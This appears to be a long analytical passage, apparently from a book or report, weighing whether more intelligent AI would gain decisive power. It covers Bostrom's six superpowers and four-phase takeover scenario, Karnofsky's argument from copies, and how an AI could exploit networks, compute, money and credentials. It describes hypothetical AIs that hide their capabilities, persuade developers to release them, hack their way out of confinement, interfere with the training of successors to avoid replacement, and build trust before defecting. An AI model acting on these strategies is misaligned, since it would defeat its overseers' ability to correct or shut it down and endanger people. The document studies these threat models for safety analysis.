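Bostrom's main evidence that greater intelligence brings greater power is our own species, which he thinks came to dominate the planet through a slight expansion of the faculties other animals have. He cites an estimate that humans appropriate 24% of the new plant growth in the planet's ecosystems each year, and we have built spacecraft and hydrogen bombs. He reasons that if a small difference in brains had such large effects, any entity with much more than human intelligence would plausibly be extremely powerful. He suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and an ordinary person might resemble the gap between that person and a beetle or a worm.

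The comparison shows that a difference in minds can lead to dominance over other species without any advantage in strength. It is much weaker evidence for a general rule, because it is a single case. Human intelligence also did not bring control quickly, since humans with roughly modern brains lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before any of them farmed.

The apes were also unusually helpless against humans. They did not build us, and they could not inspect our brains, switch us off, or use our abilities to defend themselves. People build AI and can try to do the rest. Their attempts may fail, but we can't estimate how often from the history of apes.

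### Elephants and mice

Davis objected that Bostrom had chosen the one step in the history of brains that suits his argument. Brains had grown much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, yet elephants do not rule over mice. Davis asked why a supercomputer might not be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

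A defender of Bostrom can reply that elephants have bigger brains without being much more intelligent in the way that matters. Bostrom uses elephants to show that raw computing power is not enough. But if we decide which kind of intelligence matters by looking at which animals became powerful, no animal could count against the premise. It would be true by definition, like the claim under the definition that made Stalin a genius. To apply the premise to a new machine, we have to say in advance which abilities bring power, and then check whether the machine has them.

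The elephant is therefore a counterexample to the general rule that a bigger or more complex mind is more powerful, but it does not show that machines will be harmless. One participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that a world can contain both elephants and humans, and that mice have much more to fear from humans than from elephants. The same participant thought that the supercomputers of 2014 might already be the elephants, in which case something more like a human could come next.

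Davis also accused Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence", so that a superintelligence could easily outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never claims omnipotence and that his argument does not depend on it. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is much we cannot do, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over us.

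This is right about what Bostrom's argument requires. Davis had some grounds for the charge, since Bostrom had written that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. But those claims are about power over nature, and preventing such disasters would fall far short of omnipotence. Davis's stronger point concerned power over other agents. An advantage can be decisive without being unlimited, but it takes a further argument to show that an AI's advantage over eight billion people would be decisive.

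### A million times faster

MIRI also argues from speed. Bostrom estimates that a mind could physically run at least a million times faster than a human brain, mainly because electronic parts switch and send signals so much faster than neurons. MIRI imagines a small community of AI scientists who think at this speed but are otherwise no better than human scientists. In one hour, each would do a million hours of thinking, or about 114 years, which MIRI rounds to 115. The same calculation for slower machines gives the other columns of the table.

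| Time on the clock | Thinking time at 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| One day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Three months | 2.5 years | 250 years | 250,000 years |

No two mammals differ in speed by anything close to this, so we can learn little about such a machine by comparing elephants with mice. MIRI adds that Bostrom's routes to superintelligence would be hard for evolution to find, so their absence from nature is weak evidence against them.

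Saving time may matter little when solving natural problems, since most of them will still be there next year, but the table shows how much it could matter in a conflict. If a government took one day to agree on a response, an opponent thinking at a million times human speed could have the equivalent of 2,700 years to prepare. Even at a thousand times human speed, the opponent would have almost three years.

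But MIRI calls these figures years of intellectual *progress*, which are not the same as years of thought. Humanity's progress in a century comes from millions of people and their experiments. If the world employs ten million researchers, ten AIs running at a million times human speed would do as many hours of thinking as all of them together. That would double the world's research effort, but it would not compress a century of progress into an hour. To do that, the AIs would need to be as numerous as human researchers, or to gain a great deal from each being able to follow one line of thought for centuries. They would also have to wait for experiments. MIRI grants that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the time needed to build it might matter more than the speed of thought.

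MIRI also compares the fast AIs to a person sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. Such a person could plausibly become one of the richest and most powerful people of that time. However, the traveller would be no more intelligent than the people they met. Their whole advantage would be knowledge and equipment that others had produced in the centuries between. The example supports the claim that a large technological lead brings power. It supports the premise about intelligence only if fast thinking can produce the knowledge and someone then builds the equipment.

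### Culture and cooperation

Human power as a whole may be more like the traveller's than Bostrom's comparison with apes suggests. He attributes our dominance to greater intelligence, which lets us pass culture on more efficiently, so that knowledge and technology build up. One participant in the reading group asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when the decisive change may have been a narrower one in our ability to store and communicate information. Another listed three candidates from research on human origins: the ability to use symbols, which Terrence Deacon emphasises; recursion, the ability to put one phrase or thought inside another, which Noam Chomsky considers essential to language; and the ability to share goals and intentions, which Michael Tomasello has studied.

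The best evidence for the cultural view is the last twenty thousand years, during which our brains have changed very little while our power over nature has grown enormously. One member of the group concluded that people twenty thousand years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to modern people with modern technology. Another objected that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both are partly right, because some difference in minds made culture possible, and the accumulation of culture explains most of the growth in power since then.

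If so, a lone genius is a poor model of a powerful AI. A brilliant mind that had to rediscover agriculture and metalworking would not get far. But a machine does not have to start from nothing, since developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. It could also pass on what it learns more easily than we can, by copying files. The participant who doubted the role of general intelligence made the related point that if better transmission of culture made us powerful, it could make machines powerful too.

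This inheritance is limited because companies and governments keep much of their most useful technical and military knowledge secret. A reading-group member noted that an AI might have to earn people's trust before it could learn such things. There is also disagreement about who benefits from the inheritance. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue against thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents, and compare them to earlier technologies, such as writing, that let people use information others have gathered. On that view, the models add to the power of the people who consult them. This view fits question-answering chatbots better than the systems of 2026, which can carry out long software projects on their own. A mind that learned from human culture can also still act for itself, as educated people do.

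Cooperation matters as much as knowledge. According to Patel, political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate, and without that he would have far less power, however well he planned. Patel notes that physicists do not run the world. He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Jones attributes this to intelligent people benefiting those around them by saving more and cooperating better. The national relationship may partly run the other way, because richer countries can afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Still, Trevithick's career fits Jones's findings, since he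 gained little from his engine, while the many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

The weak link between intelligence and power among individual people tells us less about machines than it might seem to, because people are fairly similar in intelligence compared with the differences Bostrom has in mind. Ambition, charm and luck can therefore easily decide who rises to the top. One reader of the anonymous essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The essay adds that powerful people make up for what they lack by hiring physicists, and concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient.

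Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. Another reader doubted that this should reassure anyone, because an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. This seems correct, but it does not show that the collective would have every kind of power. A million copies of an AI could cooperate on a research project without any human's trust. But a general's orders are effective only if others recognize the general's authority, and copies cannot replace that recognition. The copies would still not command an army or own a factory unless people gave them control of it or they managed to take it.

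Patel is also right that developers mostly make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at such tasks is only loosely connected to power. Bostrom would reply that a system good enough at AI research could give itself the social and strategic skills it lacks. MIRI, however, lists as an open question whether rapid gains in programming would carry over to other abilities or leave them far behind.

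### AI as normal technology

The most influential recent version of the objection appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" does not imply that it is unimportant. They argue that debates about superintelligence conflate capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is "the ability to modify one's environment", and they consider it what matters for judging AI's effects.

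Their argument has three main steps. First, humans became powerful by using technology, while our biology stayed much the same. Second, AI is another technology that people can use, so each improvement in AI also improves what people can do with it, and AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. Third, a capable system gets power only when people deploy it and give it access to things, so companies, regulators and other institutions can decide how much power it has. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their expectation that control will remain mostly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

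According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, if more capable systems inevitably become more powerful, safety depends on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead use institutions and incentives to keep capable systems from gaining power in the first place.

In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They describe four stages through which AI comes to affect society: building the model, turning it into products, people learning to use them, and organisations and laws adapting. Each stage has its own delays. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. They therefore do not think that recursive self-improvement,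 even if it happened, would lead to superintelligence.

Critics have attacked the second step. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that if we credit every improvement in AI to the people using it, people working with AI can never fall behind AI. Crediting them this way ignores whether they still contribute anything themselves. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov maintained for years after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By the essay's account, the human partner had become useless by about 2013, even on a winning team.

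Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, which rewards enormous amounts of fast calculation, but deny that most real tasks are like it. They think chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast political events, and that trained teams with simple tools have nearly reached that limit. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that there is no reason for the limit to lie just where the best humans are now. Each generation of forecasters has improved on the one before, from professional pundits to the "superforecasters" identified by Philip Tetlock, and then to teams of superforecasters with statistical tools. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this history supports their own view, since people improved by getting better tools and can use AI in the same way. The history does suggest that forecasting can still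 improve, but it doesn't show whether AI alone would outperform people using AI by a wide margin.

A more basic problem is that treating people and their AI as one unit works only when the AI is on their side. When asking whether an AI could gain power against the people using it, we cannot add its abilities to theirs. They would have to rely on their own abilities and on other AI systems they had reason to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's second step therefore depends on defenders having trustworthy AI nearly as good as the system they are defending against.

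The other dispute is about how well institutions would restrict access. Narayanan and Kapoor point to cautious fields such as medicine, where organisations have good reason to adopt new systems slowly. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. They also cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users will determine the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and thinks none of them will wait for slower adopters such as hospitals.

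A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice has not handed over control, so these figures measure influence at most. But they are some evidence that people can bypass an institution's rules when a tool is cheap and useful enough. AI Futures Project goes further by suggesting that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. This is much less convincing, because it assumes that intelligence converts into power over institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises this habit in writing about advanced AI, which often treats human institutions as obstacles that the technology will simply remove.

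AI Futures Project makes a better case about security. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what AI systems can reach, and to monitor and audit them, as organisations already do with other software. AI Futures Project replies that these measures work because most attackers have limited skill and give up fairly soon. An organisation that expected an attack by a determined foreign intelligence service would not rely on them alone, and a superintelligence would be at least as hard to defend against. So whether the defences hold again depends on the defenders' ability relative to the attacker's.

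More intelligence does not always bring more power, as the examples of elephants and Trevithick show. But an agent can gain decisive power over its opponents if it has a large enough advantage over them in the abilities that matter, some means of acting on the world, and enough time to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with this claim because it concerns the means of acting. They have identified something people could deny to a capable machine, but they have not shown that people would succeed in denying it to a machine much more capable than they are.

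## The six superpowers and the takeover scenario

In Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether a system that wanted to control the world could succeed, leaving aside why it would want to. The next table describes the six superpowers he thinks would matter most.

| Superpower | What the system does well | What this adds to its control of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and other ways of improving minds or groups of minds | It can make itself more intelligent |
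| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | It can reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding people and persuading them | It can recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement and sway governments |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | It can steal computing power and money, escape confinement and take over infrastructure or military robots |
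| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology | It can create weapons and surveillance systems, and eventually settle space |
| Economic productivity | Many kinds of paid intellectual work | It can buy influence, services and hardware |

Social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity would bring the system helpers, computers, weapons and money. Strategizing would let it plan how to use them, and intelligence amplification could supply whichever ability it lacked.

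### A very high standard

Bostrom explicitly requires a system to substantially exceed the rest of civilization combined before it counts as having a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity. He notes that an AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would still produce only about one ten-thousandth as much as the rest of the world economy. To have the economic productivity superpower, it would have to outproduce everyone else combined, including their AI systems.

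Bostrom's wording is looser for strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, where a system must be highly skilled compared with the rivals, targets or security experts it faces. *Superintelligence 8* applies the civilization-wide standard to all six superpowers, which fits better with Bostrom's claim that only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. Two AIs could both be far better hackers than any human expert, but they could not each be better than everyone else combined.

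Few people would doubt that a system that met this standard in all six tasks would be powerful, but it is much less clear that any system would get that far ahead while its opponents were also using AI.

### How one superpower could lead to the others

Because of indirect reach, a system with one superpower might be able to acquire the others. Suppose that an AI has only the superpower of intelligence amplification, and that its developers keep it on an isolated computer. It might proceed as follows:

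1. It studies the human writing in its memory and builds itself a better model of how people think, which makes it persuasive.
2. It persuades one of its developers to connect it to the internet.
3. It designs a module for finding flaws in software, breaks into poorly protected computers and uses them to improve itself further.
4. It does paid work online under false names, and spends the money on more computers and on people who will run errands for it.
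5. It uses all of these resources to develop new technology.

The first step is probably the weakest. An AI may be excellent at designing minds and still need practice with real people before it can manipulate them, and every clumsy attempt could alert its developers. The last step has a similar problem. Bostrom concedes in a note that a brilliant designer may still need equipment for experiments.

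An AI could also start with the strategizing superpower. Even if it couldn't improve its own code, it could plan to become the system that human researchers most want to improve.

### The four phases

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with a pre-criticality phase, in which researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. The AI has some talent for AI design but no superpower yet, and its developers can still inspect it or switch it off. This phase depends mainly on the leverage argument's first premise, that machines can come to far exceed us.

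The phase of recursive self-improvement starts when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and Bostrom supposes that the AI finishes the phase with all six superpowers. The premise of a fast takeoff matters most here, because the AI has to go from outperforming one team of programmers to the much higher standard of outperforming the rest of civilization before anyone else's system does. If several systems advance together, none of them gets a superpower.

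During covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. It persuades or hacks its way out of any confinement, gathers money and computers, and arranges for robots or people to do its physical work. Bostrom rules out any plan so poor that present-day humans can see how it would fail. He adds in a note that the AI's plan could still fail, because an AI with no better option might knowingly take a gamble with bad odds.

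The covert preparation phase assumes that intelligence brings power and that a system can act through networks, people and markets. Bostrom plays down the second assumption. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", he writes, and he thinks one willing human helper would probably be enough to complete the phase. This claim, the boldest in the scenario, depends on how easily an AI could break into computers and win people over, and on how much one helper could build. There is now some evidence about AI hacking and persuasion. On what a helper could build, Bostrom relies on an example involving nanotechnology.

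Overt implementation begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It might strike with a weapon it had developed and spread in secret. Or it might be secure enough to ignore humans, who might die out as it covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computers. The most doubtful premises here are that energy and materials don't limit the AI and that no defender keeps up with it. Bostrom also mentions takeovers in which the AI hijacks politics, manipulates markets or seizes existing weapons. These need no new technology, but he considers them unnecessarily slow, and they would give people longer to respond.

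Bostrom warns against taking the details of the takeover scenario seriously, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human could. He says a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the AI could succeed. That is reasonable, but a scenario sets such a bound only if it would work.

### Karnofsky's argument from copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2022 that a takeover might not require superintelligence. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that a company has trained an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the company could immediately run a great many copies.

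He bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10^30 calculations, and one copy then needs 10^14 calculations per second:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

So the computing power that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The result is only as reliable as its two inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same total would run only 30 million copies. But he says that using her central assumptions throughout would give a larger number of copies, because the training run would be larger too.

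The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer, until there were billions of them. To be safe from shutdown, they would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might buy it for them, or they might hide inside a company's data centre while appearing to do their jobs. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those humans even though they had no bodies here.

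Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs. Anyone who could rent enough computers could then create a large population of these AIs, so a single escaped AI might multiply with little competition for server space. Restricting the number of AIs would therefore help only if people also kept control of the spare computers.

The copies would not start with a superpower in Bostrom's strict sense. To outproduce the world's five billion people of working age, each copy would have to do the work of about 17 people. But Karnofsky mainly argues that the AIs need not be individually brilliant, and well-organised copies might count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, so the two writers disagree less than they seem to.

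Bostrom's version requires a takeoff that carries one system far beyond human ability, and then a technology powerful enough to make up for being outnumbered. Karnofsky's requires neither, but it needs an enormous amount of computing power and a population of AIs that act together against humans. He assumes this cooperation from the start. Both versions require some way to act in the physical world and some protection from being shut down early.

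### A story with many steps

A common complaint about takeover scenarios is that too many things have to go wrong. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew the scenario as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which failures would together cause an accident. For a catastrophe, six conditions must all hold:

- A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
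- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The first three conditions concern the AI's power, and the others concern what it would do with that power. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain. The next table shows what happens if every condition has the same chance of holding, independently of the others.

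| Chance of each condition | Chance of the three about power | Chance of all six |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% |

Even someone who finds each condition fairly likely should therefore be less confident in the whole scenario. The objection is strongest against detailed stories, because each added detail could turn out differently.

But the conditions are not independent. An AI intelligent enough to complete a takeoff is also more likely to defeat containment, so the chance of each condition should be estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. There are also several ways to complete some steps. If an AI has three independent ways to get physical work done, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%.

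Neither reply fully answers the objection. Alternative routes don't help with a condition that every route shares, such as the possibility of a takeoff, and one good defence could block several routes at once. Close monitoring of an AI's computers, for instance, might prevent it from both hacking and earning money. We also learn little from the number of conditions alone. Barrett and Baum's "containment fails" covers most of what Bostrom spreads over two phases, and someone could split it into ten steps without making a takeover any less likely.

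### Unity and secrecy

Bostrom usually writes about a single AI with one set of goals. Such an AI has an important advantage over human conspirators, who might betray one another. He imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty might then turn on the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five on the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first seizure. A unified AI does not face this problem, but a population of AIs might.

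A later scenario also began with a single, unified AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world. The video series AI in Context retold the story with many separate copies that resemble scaled-up language models instead of a single mind. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. That may be true, but the copies would still need to share an aim and trust one another, which would be easier for identical copies than for systems from competing companies.

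Karnofsky has since put more weight on this difficulty. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination between AIs at different companies. But he thinks we would be in serious trouble if nearly all the AIs wanted to take over, even if their reasons differed. He had made a similar argument in 2022 against the idea that a balance of power would protect us, because rival AIs restrain one another only if they don't prefer to join forces.

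Someone would also probably notice the preparations. An AI would have to learn to deceive people while it was still weak enough to make mistakes, so its developers might catch it. Cold Takes predicts some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. The warnings might therefore not make it clear when to act.

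Karnofsky gives a better answer in the interview. He suggests that an AI's best early strategy might be to do nothing wrong. If it is helpful and honest, people will put it in charge of more and more and make it more powerful themselves, and there would be little suspicious activity to detect. He thinks a biological weapon would be one of the worst choices, because it would alarm everyone without giving the AI control. This early strategy is quite different from the sudden strike Bostrom describes, although Bostrom's AI would wait until it was much stronger.

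Waiting is risky for the AI, because developers may replace it with a newer model that does not share its goals. Karnofsky therefore thinks an AI might try to interfere with the training of its successors, and that people should watch for this above all. An AI that expects to be replaced has to take risks sooner, which gives its developers a better chance of catching it.

Better security could also make preparation harder. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that governments could improve cybersecurity and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but argues that even a massive effort probably wouldn't help much against an adversary smarter than humans. That argument is persuasive for an AI that has completed its takeoff, but it doesn't show that the same defences would fail against a system at roughly human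 level. Karnofsky thinks that making a takeover very hard at that stage could leave us much better placed later.

### Would an AI want a more powerful successor?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans raised a different problem for the phase of recursive self-improvement. If people cannot be sure of controlling an AI more powerful than they are, an AI may have the same problem with its successors. Gans analyzes this problem for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

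His model is a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take everything from the weak. Rank people by strength, s, from 0 to 1, and let f(s) be the resources held by people of strength s. An AI that raises its own strength to y, at a cost of c(y), ends up with:

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

If the next person's resources are always worth more than what the AI must spend to become strong enough to take them, the AI takes everything. Suppose that f(s) = 1 for everyone, so the total is also 1. If reaching strength y uses y²/4 in resources, the AI does best by taking everything, which leaves it with 0.75 after that spending. If reaching strength y uses y², the AI stops halfway, because any further gain in strength would use more resources than it brought in.

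Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use all available resources to become stronger still, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would get at least some paperclips without the specialist, so it never switches the specialist on. It may still employ research AIs, because they have no power to take its resources, and it obtains what it needs by trade.

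Gans's result depends heavily on separating research from power. In Bostrom's scenario, skill at AI research is a route to power, so a research AI might become dangerous without any specialist. Gans also admits he cannot say whether an AI could improve itself as one continuous system while keeping its original goals. If it could, it would again have reason to take everything.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a related argument that doesn't rely on the jungle economy. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), he argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, since the improved versions would threaten the originals. An AI may not reduce this threat much by editing itself instead of building a separate successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, finds no deep difference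 between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals stable. Salib also points out that if an AI's goals changed during an upgrade, the upgraded version would want to keep the changed goals.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives some mathematical support for this worry. In its model, an agent that chooses its actions imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goals as it modifies itself, while an agent that only lacks knowledge does not. But this gives an AI reason for caution only if it recognises the danger. On the Lawfare podcast, Salib limited his conclusion to cases where AIs learn to understand the risk before they learn to improve themselves. An AI that learned in the other order might improve itself anyway and end up with goals that neither it nor its developers had chosen.

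An AI might also avoid the problem by increasing capability in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that each generation would only have to pass its goals to a slightly more capable successor, and that AIs may be able to interpret one another's minds more easily than humans can. The essay offers this as a reason for optimism about AIs that begin with good goals, but the method would work equally well for bad goals. Small errors could still add up over many generations.

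Gans's argument largely doesn't apply to Karnofsky's scenario, because an AI that copies itself creates no conflict over goals: if it wants the world to contain more paperclips, so does its copy. Running the same AI on faster computers is similarly safe from the AI's point of view. Even an AI that refused to design anything cleverer than itself could therefore become much more powerful.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Gans and Salib have shown why such an AI might still refuse, but its developers may make the decision instead, and they have their own reasons to continue. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, expects strong incentives to keep making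 the leading systems more capable. Gans's AI refuses to build a stronger successor because the successor would leave it with no paperclips, while refusing would leave it with some. If its developers are going to replace it anyway, refusing may also leave it with none, and its best remaining option is to help build the successor and try to pass on its goals.

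## What an AI could gain through computer networks

In the takeover scenario that Bostrom describes, the AI could use hacking to get computers, money and access to infrastructure long before it had factories of its own. A network could offer an AI four things: information that other people have stored, more computers to run on, money and credentials (the passwords and keys that identify a user to a system), and access to physical infrastructure. Each has different limits, so an AI might gain a lot of one and very little of another.

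A review of the book on the website Fourmilab illustrates the claim with a paperclip factory's internet-connected computer, which becomes superintelligent and copies itself around the world overnight. Small programs have spread faster than that, but a large AI model would need much more from the machines it reached.

### Why connection multiplies a small start

A burglar has to do most of the work again at each house, while an attacker on a network can do the hard part once and reuse it. If finding a flaw in a program costs F, and using it against one more machine costs v, then an attack on n machines has an average cost per machine of

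F/n + v

If an attack has a fixed cost of $1 million plus ten cents per machine, attacking one machine costs slightly over $1 million, but attacking a million machines costs $1.10 each. One attack can reach that many machines because so many people run the same software. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

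Copying software costs almost nothing, and a signal in optical fibre can reach the other side of the world in about a tenth of a second. In January 2003 a self-copying program called Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes.

A network also offers many chances to succeed. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into each of 300 organisations, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. This helps an AI that needs a foothold anywhere, but much less if the AI has to get into one particular place, such as a military command network.

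### Information

Developers have already trained large models on much of the public web, so a connection mainly gives an AI recent and private information. Private information can be very valuable. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, which include details of debts, relatives and foreign contacts.

An AI would get more out of stolen data than a human spy would. A terabyte of plain text contains roughly 170 billion words, and a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need almost 1,300 years to finish it. Thousands of copies of an AI could read it in days and cross-check every name.

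But some secrets are on paper or on isolated networks, and much practical knowledge exists only in the habits of skilled workers. Stolen files may also be out of date, or may be fakes that defenders planted. Information gives an AI little power until the AI can use it to persuade someone, break into something or build something.

### More computers to run on

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers its developers set by training it. A computer has to hold them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The next table assumes one byte per parameter and compares the H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, with a laptop that has 16 gigabytes.

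| Parameters | Memory needed | H100 chips | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 1 | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 | 63 |
| 10 trillion | 10,000 GB | 125 | 625 |

Most of the world's connected machines are phones, laptops, cameras and office computers that could not run a frontier model. The leading companies mostly keep the size of their models secret, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Engineers can compress a model to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality, but long tasks need extra memory beyond that. A server with eight H100 GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes.

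An AI could try to split itself across many small machines, but they would have to pass results along a chain to produce each word-fragment. With 100 machines and a delay of 30 milliseconds between each machine and the next, one fragment would take about three seconds, and a page of text most of an hour. The Petals project did something similar in 2022 with volunteers' graphics cards, running a model with 176 billion parameters at about one fragment a second. Such a network could work on many problems at the same time, but each line of thought would be slower than a person's, so the AI would lose the speed that makes it dangerous in a conflict.

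A superintelligence would want data centres, and it could copy itself to them quickly. A terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, but only 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If every copy sent the file on at the faster speed, the number of copies would double every 13 minutes. Fourmilab's "overnight" is therefore realistic for the copying itself, but the number of suitable machines would limit the spread.

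Those machines are expensive, and a fairly small number of companies own most of them. These companies rent out their chips by the hour, so they have a financial reason to notice when some go missing. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations per second, so even at full efficiency the 300 million copies in the Cold Takes scenario would need 30 million H100s. An AI could hardly steal that many without anyone noticing, although it might use them openly if their owners chose to run it.

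This limit is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Developers keep getting the same ability from less hardware, so a model that needs a server this year may later run on a good desktop computer. An AI also does not have to run on a machine to use it. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long, about one three-billionth the size of a trillion-parameter model. An AI in a single data centre could write small programs that copy files or pass on messages from millions of ordinary computers. This would give it a very wide reach, but defenders could still stop it by finding the data centre and switching it off.

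### Money and credentials

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. That sum would rent about 85,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour, a typical price at the time. An AI that could steal and spend that much would no longer need to hijack computers.

Stolen money is harder to spend than to steal. Cloud companies check who their large customers are, and investigators can trace cryptocurrency and ask exchanges to freeze it. Banks can also stop a suspicious transfer. In 2016 hackers tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, but only $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. An AI might attract less suspicion by earning money through ordinary work.

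Stolen credentials may be more useful than cash. They make an intruder look like an authorised user, and one account often contains credentials for others. Using them also requires no brilliant discovery. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. However, an organisation that discovers its credentials have been stolen can cancel them within minutes.

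### Reach into physical infrastructure

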